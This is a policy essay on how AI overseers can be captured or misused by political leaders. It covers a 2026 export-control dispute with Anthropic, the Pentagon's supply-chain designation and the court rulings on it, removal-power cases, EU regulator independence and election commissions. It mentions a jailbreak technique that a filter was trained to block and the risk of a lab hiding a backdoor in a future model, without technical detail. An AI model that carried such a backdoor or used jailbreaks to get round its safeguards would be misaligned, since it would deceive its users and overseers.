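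The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, had not taken the government's request seriously, and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. People close to the company said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They said officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because there is no written request or response deadline on record.

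The letter's legal basis was also new. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, Commerce often tells chip companies by private letter that sales to a particular Chinese customer need a licence. It had never applied such a letter so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

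On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a national security problem.

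In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help its testers, and computing power. The reports of malicious activity may contain user records.

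### Was it retaliation?

By June the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the president had called it a "radical left, woke company". Just Security reported that some people therefore suspected the government of singling the company out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the administration could now use export controls or a supply-chain label against any lab it disliked, with no public standard, published reasons or proper appeal. The administration said it had imposed the controls because Anthropic had responded badly to a real security problem.

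The public evidence fits a hasty security decision better than an act of revenge. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the controls did not cover the company's other models. The government also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month. But if weaker models from other companies could do everything in Amazon's report, it is hard to see why only Anthropic's models needed an export licence. Commerce could have answered that objection by publishing a comparison, but it published nothing, so a lab on worse terms with the president cannot know whether good safeguards will protect it.

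A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would have made the dispute easier to settle. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The government might well have scored it higher, but the two sides could then have argued about a specific test result. Because Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, an overseer that adopts it should check the scores itself to avoid replacing political discretion with the industry's.

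Mayer Brown also suggested that once Commerce knows which technical features worry it, it could publish them in the export rules' existing category for newly controlled technologies. Any lab could then check its own model before release.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The earlier dispute began with a contract that had let defence agencies use Claude since 2024 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

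The Pentagon had a reasonable case for finding another supplier. Its leaders answer to an elected president, and they did not want a company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

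On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

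The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) said in a court brief that it did not receive the Pentagon's full written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how much a judge can do with written reasons, even poor ones. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

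The statute in that case, section 3252 of the military procurement code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices saying no milder measures were available, without discussing any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

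The future-version argument deserves more weight than the memo gave it, because testers can miss a well-hidden backdoor. Lin answered that any supplier of AI models poses the same danger, and that only its public disagreement with the Pentagon set Anthropic apart. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought Lin had underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

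The second case concerned section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The section covers sabotage by "any person", so it is easier to satisfy than a law about adversaries. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, the first President Bush appointed Henderson, and Joe Biden appointed Lin.

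Anthropic has therefore won in one court and lost in the other over the same dispute. Lin's ruling stops the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps the company out of Pentagon work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three other major cases.

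### The legal test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech, even through a power it could otherwise use lawfully. A company that alleges retaliation has to prove that:

1. it engaged in protected speech;
2. the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak; and
3. the speech was a substantial reason for the action.

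The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to pressure on a critic's business partners. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA, the gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim go forward, holding that a regulator may criticise a group but may not threaten companies with enforcement to make them punish the group's speech. Hegseth's order to military contractors similarly used their dependence on the Pentagon to isolate Anthropic.

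*Media Matters v. FTC* involved a demand closer to what an AI overseer might make. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, had reported that the social network X showed major companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC, under Andrew Ferguson, demanded the group's internal documents for an investigation into advertising boycotts. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August while the case continued. She found that Media Matters would probably prove retaliation, partly because Ferguson's aides had attacked the group before joining the agency and because the group's journalists had already become more cautious. An overseer can therefore break the law by demanding a critic's records in retaliation, before it imposes any penalty.

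Lin had unusually good evidence of motive in the Anthropic case. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. No official recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public, and the government punished the company the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without going public, and that it acted only after the refusal. Lin thought the private negotiations had been too friendly for that to be true.

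The government normally has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because it needs to run its own operations efficiently. Lin held that this freedom did not excuse a permanent ban across every agency and a boycott by private companies, since no ordinary customer can order either. The distinction between customer and regulator matters for the NSA because its parent department is also the labs' customer.

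More discreet officials would have been much harder to beat in court. Lin contrasted the case with a 2026 case in which the appeals court for the western states upheld a Trump order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. The order itself contained no such language and had a plausible security purpose. The Commerce letter of 12 June gave almost no reasons, so Anthropic would have found little in it to quote as proof of bad motive. Unless a law requires reasons, careful officials can protect themselves from such challenges by writing less.

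### Why national security weakens the test

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security because officials have intelligence and expertise that courts lack. They also defer because wrongly blocking a security measure could contribute to a disaster, while a wrongly punished company mostly loses money. In a retaliation case, this deference helps the government when it has to show that it would have taken the same action without a retaliatory motive. Officials can nearly always name some security risk in a frontier model, and a judge who accepts their prediction has little reason left to ask about motive.

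The D.C. Circuit had shown this reluctance in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon buys AI during a war. That comparison leaves out the other companies that may keep quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

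Urgency can also remove a company's chance to reply. In August the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about the Chinese laser-sensor maker Hesai, that the Pentagon should normally show a company the unclassified evidence and hear its answer before labelling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later a panel of the same court accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic at once on urgent national security grounds. Lin had found no urgency, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude and decides when to install each new version.

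Secrecy makes review even harder. If the secretary limits what he discloses about a section 3252 decision, a clause in the law appears to bar any federal court from reviewing it. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the clause. In Anthropic's case, the government filed its whole record on the public docket, and Lin relied heavily on it. A future administration might keep more of its record secret.

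### How quickly the courts acted

Readers can compare the two disputes using the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the dates in Lin's order.

| Dispute | First ruling | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, California | Judge blocks it 17 days after the suit | 171 days after the suit |
| Supply-chain designation, D.C. Circuit | Court refuses to suspend it 30 days after the petition | 200 days after the petition |
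| Export controls | None before Commerce lifted them on day 18 | None |

If Anthropic had sued over the export controls on the evening the letter arrived, and a judge had moved as fast as Judge Lin did in March, an order would have come on 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted the controls. At the pace of the D.C. Circuit, which had agreed to expedite the case before it, a first ruling would have come on 12 July and a final one in late December.

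Legion LegalTech, a software company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later. Lin used the Administrative Procedure Act to strike down the Pentagon's designation as arbitrary, but export decisions are exempt from most of that law. To win against Commerce, a company therefore has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond its statute.

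Ordinary review therefore does little for a lab whose model is already offline. It helped Anthropic more in the Pentagon dispute, where the government wanted to exclude the company for years and Lin's first order kept most of its customers from leaving. A ban of two or three weeks can harm a lab before a judge has read the filings, especially if a competitor launches in the meantime. A lab that later wins in court generally can't recover its lost sales from the government. Suing individual officials is no easier. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

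Labs may also prefer not to sue. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter arrived, and that open conflict with the administration could have disrupted the sale. The company called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. It got its models back, but no court decided whether the order was legal, and Commerce can use the same power again.

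### Interim relief and a statutory clock

Interim relief is a temporary court order that protects one side until the judge can decide the case. The fastest kind, a temporary restraining order, can come within days and normally lasts up to 14 days. To get one, a lab has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. A lab that hasn't seen the government's evidence will struggle to show that it will probably win, and few judges would put a model back online despite a warning that it helps hackers.

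A judge could still order something narrower. In June, for example, a court might have let Anthropic restore access for users who proved they were American, or ordered Commerce to show its evidence to company lawyers with security clearance. Commerce's decision to readmit trusted partners on 26 June suggests that less drastic measures were possible, and a judge might have pressed for them in the first week.

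Congress could make emergency orders expire. For example, the law might let an overseer take a model offline immediately, but end the order after seven days unless the government gives a judge written findings and test results for comparable models. The judge would then have another seven days to decide whether the evidence met a published standard, with help from a technical expert who works for neither side. The government would have to prove its case, and it could not issue a new order on the same facts.

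On that timetable Fable 5 could still have been offline for 14 days, a small improvement on 18. But if Commerce had been unwilling to put its reasons in writing, the model would have returned after seven days. The lab also would not have had to make promises about future models to get this one back. And because the review would have started automatically, its executives would not have had to decide whether to sue the president.

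The judge might still defer too much, and officials in a hurry might write poor findings about a real danger. A week may also be too short to investigate a complicated attack, so the law should allow one extension if the government can name specific tests it has not finished. Even then, someone outside the administration would see the evidence while the order was still in force, which nobody outside it had the power to do in June.

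## Appointing and removing the people in charge

Deadlines and written findings make a biased decision easier to challenge, but someone still has to make the decision. Johnnie Walters could lock the White House's list of Democrats in a safe because he was still running the IRS. A president who can quickly replace such an official can appoint someone more willing to comply instead of arguing about evidence or procedure.

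### How terms and removal rules work together

Legislatures usually protect an agency's leaders by combining several rules. They put a board in charge and give its members fixed terms, often longer than the president's. They stagger the terms so that seats open one at a time. They also allow only for-cause removal, which means the president may dismiss members for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, but not for how they voted.

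Each of these rules is weak without the others. A 14-year term does little to protect a board member whom the president can fire at any time. For-cause protection without a fixed term would let a bad appointee stay for life. If all the terms ended on the same day, a new president could lawfully fill the whole board at once, and the removal rule would then protect those appointees.

A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever will decide on it, especially towards the end of the first. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can't be reappointed after serving a full term, but members of the FTC can.

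No removal rule makes up for bad appointments. If a president appoints a loyalist to a seat protected from removal, that protection also applies under the next president. The main American check on appointments is the Senate, which must confirm the members of most federal boards.

### How long a new president waits for a majority

If a board has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, one seat opens every *T/n* years. A new president with no allies on the board waits up to *T/n* years for the first opening, then needs *m* − 1 more openings to appoint a majority of *m* members. The total wait is therefore between (*m* − 1)*T/n* and *mT/n* years, if nobody leaves early.

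| Board | Seats | Term | A seat opens every | Seats for a majority | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 4 | 6 to 8 years |
| FTC | 5 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 3 | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
| A hypothetical AI board | 5 | 10 years | 2 years | 3 | 4 to 6 years |

Terms at the Federal Reserve end in January of even-numbered years, and presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years. A president who started with no allies on the board would fill a fourth seat, and so gain a majority, a little over seven years later, near the end of a second term. At the FTC, the same president would probably have a majority before the next election. A five-seat AI board would need terms of at least ten years to prevent a president from gaining a majority that quickly. The drawback of such long terms is that an AI expert's knowledge may be out of date in two years.

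Real waits differ from these figures. Members resign or die, and each early departure gives the president an extra appointment. Cook, for example, joined the Federal Reserve in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. But members of both bodies may stay on after their terms end until a successor takes over, so a hostile Senate can make the president wait longer. Most new presidents also inherit some allies. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats. The Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, which left Trump one Senate confirmation short of a majority.

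The president can also gain influence over a commission before winning a majority on it, by choosing its chair. Trump named Andrew Ferguson chairman of the FTC on the first day of his second term, and the chairman runs the staff. When Congress created the commission in 1914, the members elected their own chair.

Long staggered terms also slow down reformers. If one president manages to fill a board with partisans, an honest successor faces the same wait for a new majority, which at the Federal Reserve is 6 to 8 years.

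A president who can remove members at will can cut all of these waits to a day. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The commission's rules base a quorum on the number of members in office, so the two Republicans left could carry on without Trump having to wait for the Senate to confirm anyone.

### *Humphrey's Executor* and the ruling that replaced it

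The law allowed Trump to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these when he removed the two Democratic commissioners, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

President Franklin Roosevelt had done almost the same thing in 1933. He fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner two years into a seven-year term, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC did not exercise any of the president's executive power, because it mostly helped Congress by filling in the details of a law and the courts by judging cases. For the next 90 years Congress relied on that decision to create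 dozens of protected boards, covering everything from labour disputes to nuclear power.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so other officials do it on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that if these officials could defy the president and keep their jobs, they would be using the president's power against the president's wishes, and voters would no longer know whom to blame. He relied heavily on the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could already dismiss their heads.

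He also doubted that independent agencies had ever been very independent. In his view, protecting officials from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress, which controls their budgets. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in court, and the majority counted all of that as executive power. The power to order a frontier lab to hold back a model would almost certainly count as executive too.

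Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and leaves Congress to create and organise federal offices. Congress had been protecting boards since 1887, when it set up a commission to regulate the railways, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. She did not deny that accountability matters, but objected that the majority had treated it as the only concern, when the founders also cared about stability and impartial administration. The president already chose the FTC's members and its chair, influenced its budget, and could dismiss anyone who neglected the job or abused it.

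She also warned that a president could turn unprotected agencies against enemies and use them to reward allies. She cited the FTC as an example of how quickly the other safeguards fail. The law caps each party at three of the five seats, but a president can get around the cap by firing everyone from the other party and leaving their seats empty.

### Does accountability to the president prevent capture?

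The majority's argument is a serious one for AI. A president may inherit an overseer whose members favour the previous party's donors or are incompetent. Voters who elected a president to change that can fairly complain if he or she can't replace those members for six years. It is also uncomfortable to let people voters can't remove decide whether a new technology reaches the public.

But voters can only punish abuses they find out about. Because the NSA's tests are secret, the public would probably never learn that its director had delayed a lab's model over the founder's politics. A second-term president doesn't face the voters again. And the abuses include reading an opponent's campaign records, which could affect the election that is supposed to hold the president to account. The argument works reasonably well for open disagreements over policy, such as how strict the safety threshold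 should be, but hardly at all for secret favours and punishments.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, also worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies power to write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. Gorsuch asked whether a business out of favour with the White House could survive an investigation by one agency, then a hostile rule from a second and an in-house trial at a third. A frontier lab could easily be in that position, since several agencies already have power over it.

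Gorsuch also pointed out that the change will be hard to reverse. Congress can hand over power by a simple majority, but a president will probably veto any bill to take it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He wanted the courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate. Congress can still avoid this problem with AI because it has not yet given any agency broad power over frontier models. A bill granting narrow power now would be far easier to pass than a later bill cutting back a broad grant.

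*Slaughter* changed little for the people who currently oversee American labs. The director of the NSA, the head of CAISSI and the director of national intelligence never had for-cause protection. The exception is Ferguson, who sits on the Super Intelligence Force as chairman of a commission that Congress meant to be independent, and whom the president can now fire at will.

Under the majority's reasoning, an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president. Roberts cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", so Congress might be able to protect a body that only tests models and reports its findings from presidential control. The body would have to leave every decision about restrictions to someone else. It would probably also have to rely on labs to hand over their models voluntarily, because the majority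 treated enforcing a law against private parties as executive power. No court has ruled on such a design for AI.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, five justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve while her lawsuit continued. He had announced her dismissal in August 2025, five days after Bill Pulte published his mortgage-fraud referral. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

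Roberts also wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. He explained that the founders had deliberately kept central banking away from politicians. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered only to private shareholders. The president appointed just five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the bank's credit. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to both banks and upheld its for-cause rule.

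Many readers found the exception hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that Justice Elena Kagan had called an earlier version of it a "puzzle" because the Federal Reserve's independence has the same legal basis as other agencies' independence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that Roberts did not give very extensive reasoning when he confirmed the exception. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* partly because she saw a serious tension between the exception and *Slaughter*.

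An AI overseer could not easily claim the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for a founding-era model before protecting anyone else. Sotomayor asked why avoiding political interference should matter only for interest rates. Her question is a good one and clearly applies to AI testing, but she was in the minority.

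*Cook* still shows what for-cause protection gives an official, starting with a hearing. Because Federal Reserve governors serve a fixed term and the president may remove them only for cause, the majority held that Trump had to give Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement, though an exchange of written papers would have.

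Second, a judge decides whether the president had cause. The government had argued that no court could review the question, or that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness counted as cause. Cook argued that only failures in office and ineligibility for the post counted, which would have excluded anything in her private life before she joined the board. Roberts rejected both positions. He called for a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A court should ask whether the allegation shows that the official is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone more agreeable.

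Nobody yet knows the most important point, which is whether a false statement on a mortgage form, made before the official took office, would be enough cause to fire the official. For this reason, Good Authority, a politics site, described the Fed's protection as hanging by a "tenuous thread." Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully than Trump did.

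The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump promised to act immediately. The "committee of inquiry" he set up in October looks like an attempt to provide the missing hearing. Roberts's opinion mentions that President William Howard Taft also convened a "committee of inquiry" before deciding whether to fire two customs officials.

A careful president could get around for-cause protection by searching an official's past for grounds for removal. This is easier for an administration that holds everyone's tax returns and mortgage files, so for-cause protection works much better when limits on access to personal records also work.

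The third benefit, the most valuable in practice, was the majority's holding that a judge may keep a governor in office until the case is over. Cook was still on the board and still fighting her removal in November 2026, 15 months after Trump announced he had fired her. Slaughter won in two lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her, and nine months later it ruled against her.

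### What Congress can still do

Congress can no longer limit the reasons for which the president may fire members of a board that enforces rules against AI labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what Congress can still do. It can take powers back from an agency, break it up or abolish it. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can also control how an agency makes decisions, for example by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes.

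Voting rules look the most promising against capture. Suppose an AI board has five seats, allows no more than three members from one party, and needs four votes to restrict a model. The president's three allies then need at least one vote from the other party. If the president fires both opponents, the remaining three can't restrict anything. The law has to require four votes, not four-fifths of the members in office, because otherwise the three allies could restrict models on their own once the opponents were fired.

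This prevents the president from using the board against a rival's lab, but not from disabling the board. Something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers. It has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, it had two, and it went most of the year without a quorum. An AI board without a quorum could not stop the president's friends from making a dangerous release.

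If models above a danger threshold stay restricted until the board decides, the president could also block a rival's model indefinitely by leaving the board without a quorum. To prevent this, Congress would need to let a court lift the restriction whenever the board lacked a quorum.

The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. Ordinary quorum rules, which some boards already have, are therefore fairly safe. A four-vote rule that Congress adopted specifically to offset *Slaughter* is less safe. A future president could argue that it lets an opponent veto the use of executive power, and no court has ruled on that argument.

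Several other options are also untested:

- Congress could require the president to give it notice and reasons before a dismissal takes effect. It already does so for inspectors general, though Trump ignored the rule in 2025. A court might see a short delay as harmless, or as a limit on the power that *Slaughter* says Congress can't limit.
- It could let board members elect their own chair again. Roberts did not rule on this, but his reasoning leaves room for a president to object to a chair whom the president did not choose.
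- It could protect lower-ranking officials, such as a chief tester who works under a removable director. The Supreme Court has upheld protections of this kind in the past. In *Slaughter* it did not say whether they survive, and the dissenters thought its reasoning threatened them.

Congress has more freedom to restrict who is appointed. It has long set qualifications for federal posts, and could require that most members of an AI board have experience in computer security or biology. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the main precedent for the president's removal power, the Supreme Court accepted qualifications as long as they leave the president a real choice. Such requirements would exclude unqualified cronies, but the president could still appoint a well-qualified partisan.

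Presidents often weaken the Senate's role by filling posts with acting officials who never face a confirmation vote for that job, as Trump did when he made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Congress could also pass a law allowing only an agency's senior career official to serve as acting head. The president would then have to nominate someone the Senate would accept or leave the agency under a leader the White House had not picked.

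None of these measures gives an individual member the time Cook had. An AI commissioner who refuses an improper request can still be fired the same day. Even the best voting rule only reduces what the president gains from the firing.

### Complete independence in the European Union

European law takes almost the opposite approach to accountability. The General Data Protection Regulation requires every EU member state to have an authority that enforces data protection law and acts with "complete independence". The authority's members serve for at least four years and may not take instructions from anyone. A government may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The authority must also have its own staff and budget.

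The EU's Court of Justice has read the phrase strictly. In a 2010 case, Germany defended letting its regional governments supervise the authorities that policed private companies. It argued, much as Roberts later did, that democracy required this supervision because ministers answer to parliament and parliament answers to the voters. The judges held that the mere risk of political influence broke the rule, since officials under supervision might start obeying in advance. They thought democracy did not need a chain of command as long as parliament could appoint the authority's leaders, define its powers and demand reports, and people could challenge its decisions in court.

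Two years later the same court ruled against Austria, partly because its chancellor had an unconditional right to information about everything the data protection authority did. The White House's informal request for reports from CAISI would raise concerns under that standard, even if nobody had changed any findings.

A government can end an official's term early by replacing the institution instead of firing the official, as Hungary did. In 2008 its parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for six years. Viktor Orbán's government then brought in a new constitution, which replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority from 1 January 2012. Jóri lost his post with almost three years of his term left. The new authority's head, Attila Péterfalvi, received a nine-year term.

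Hungary said that it had only reorganised the system, and that no one was entitled to lead an office that no longer existed. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities, but held that it may not cut short a promised term by doing so. Otherwise, every official would know that the government could do the same again. Hungary could have let Jóri lead the new body until September 2014, or delayed the change until then.

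The court ruled in his favour on 8 April 2014, but he didn't get his job back. He had been out of office for 27 months, and his original term had less than six months left. Reinstating him would have meant removing Péterfalvi, who by then had a protected term of his own. Other governments learned from the ruling where the limit was, but Orbán's government kept the new head it had wanted.

Humphrey's estate also won too late for him to return to office, and received only money. Cook kept her job because a judge acted within about two weeks, before anyone had replaced her. Any law that gives an AI overseer's leaders secure terms should therefore let them stay in office while they sue, and bar the government from appointing a permanent successor in the meantime. It should also specify what happens to them if the government abolishes the agency, since that is the obvious next way to remove them.

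The EU's AI Act protects the independence of regulators much less than the EU's data protection law does. National authorities that enforce the act must work "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them enough money and expertise. But the act does not generally guarantee their leaders a minimum term or protect them from dismissal. A government could name an ordinary department of a ministry as its AI authority, as long as the department works impartially.

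The act has stricter rules for some politically sensitive uses, including high-risk AI systems for policing, border control and the courts, and systems meant to influence how people vote. A country must choose its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to oversee them. The drafters evidently saw that a ruling party might misuse control over such systems.

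Frontier models mostly fall outside these national rules, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The act sets no fixed term for the office's director, a Commission official whom the Commission can move to another post.

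## Dividing seats between parties: the record of election commissions

Secure terms protect whoever holds a seat, so much depends on who fills it. Governments have long faced this problem with election commissions, because the politicians who appoint the officials often compete in the elections those officials run. Whichever side loses has to believe the commission's result. An AI overseer that can hold back a lab's model needs similar trust from rival parties and from the labs.

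### Four ways to choose the members

Some commissions give rival parties equal numbers of seats and require at least one vote from each side for any decision. Each party's members can block and expose an unfair proposal from the other's, so the members don't have to be neutral. However, the ACE Project, an online guide to running elections, warns that bargaining over political issues can make it hard to keep to the electoral calendar, and in extreme cases can paralyse the whole process.

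Other countries prefer non-partisan experts. In the Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Management Survey Europe Report* (2020), 18 countries reported choosing the head of their election body mainly for professional qualifications, and 16 reported the same for board members. Experts suit AI testing because it requires technical knowledge, but requiring neutral experts adds little protection if the president alone decides who counts as one.

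Brazil relies mostly on judges. Five of the seven members of its Superior Electoral Court come from the country's two highest courts. In November 2022, President Jair Bolsonaro's party asked the court to throw out the votes from more than half of the voting machines. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, rejected the request within a day. Judges are used to giving reasons and already have secure jobs. But the same court runs the election, polices the campaign and hears the complaints, and Moraes's critics objected to its orders to remove online posts. Most judges overseeing AI would also need help to assess a test of a model's hacking skills.

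A 2014 reform in Mexico required two-thirds of the lower house to agree on the members of the national election council, who served nine-year terms. If the deputies could not agree, they drew names by lot from a shortlist, as they did for four seats in March 2023. The lottery left neither side much to gain by stalling, but it made control of the shortlist more valuable. A two-thirds rule protects the opposition only while no coalition has two-thirds of the seats, and Mexico's governing coalition won more than that in 2024.

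### The US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the civil law on campaign money. Congress created it after the Watergate scandal and gave it six seats, and no party may hold more than three. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. The FEC generally needs four votes to carry out its core functions, including opening an investigation, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*.

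Suppose a president's three allies on the FEC want to investigate the opposition's biggest donor a month before an election. They need a fourth vote, and the other three members will refuse unless the evidence is strong. A tied vote means no investigation, so the president's party can't start a purely partisan one by itself.

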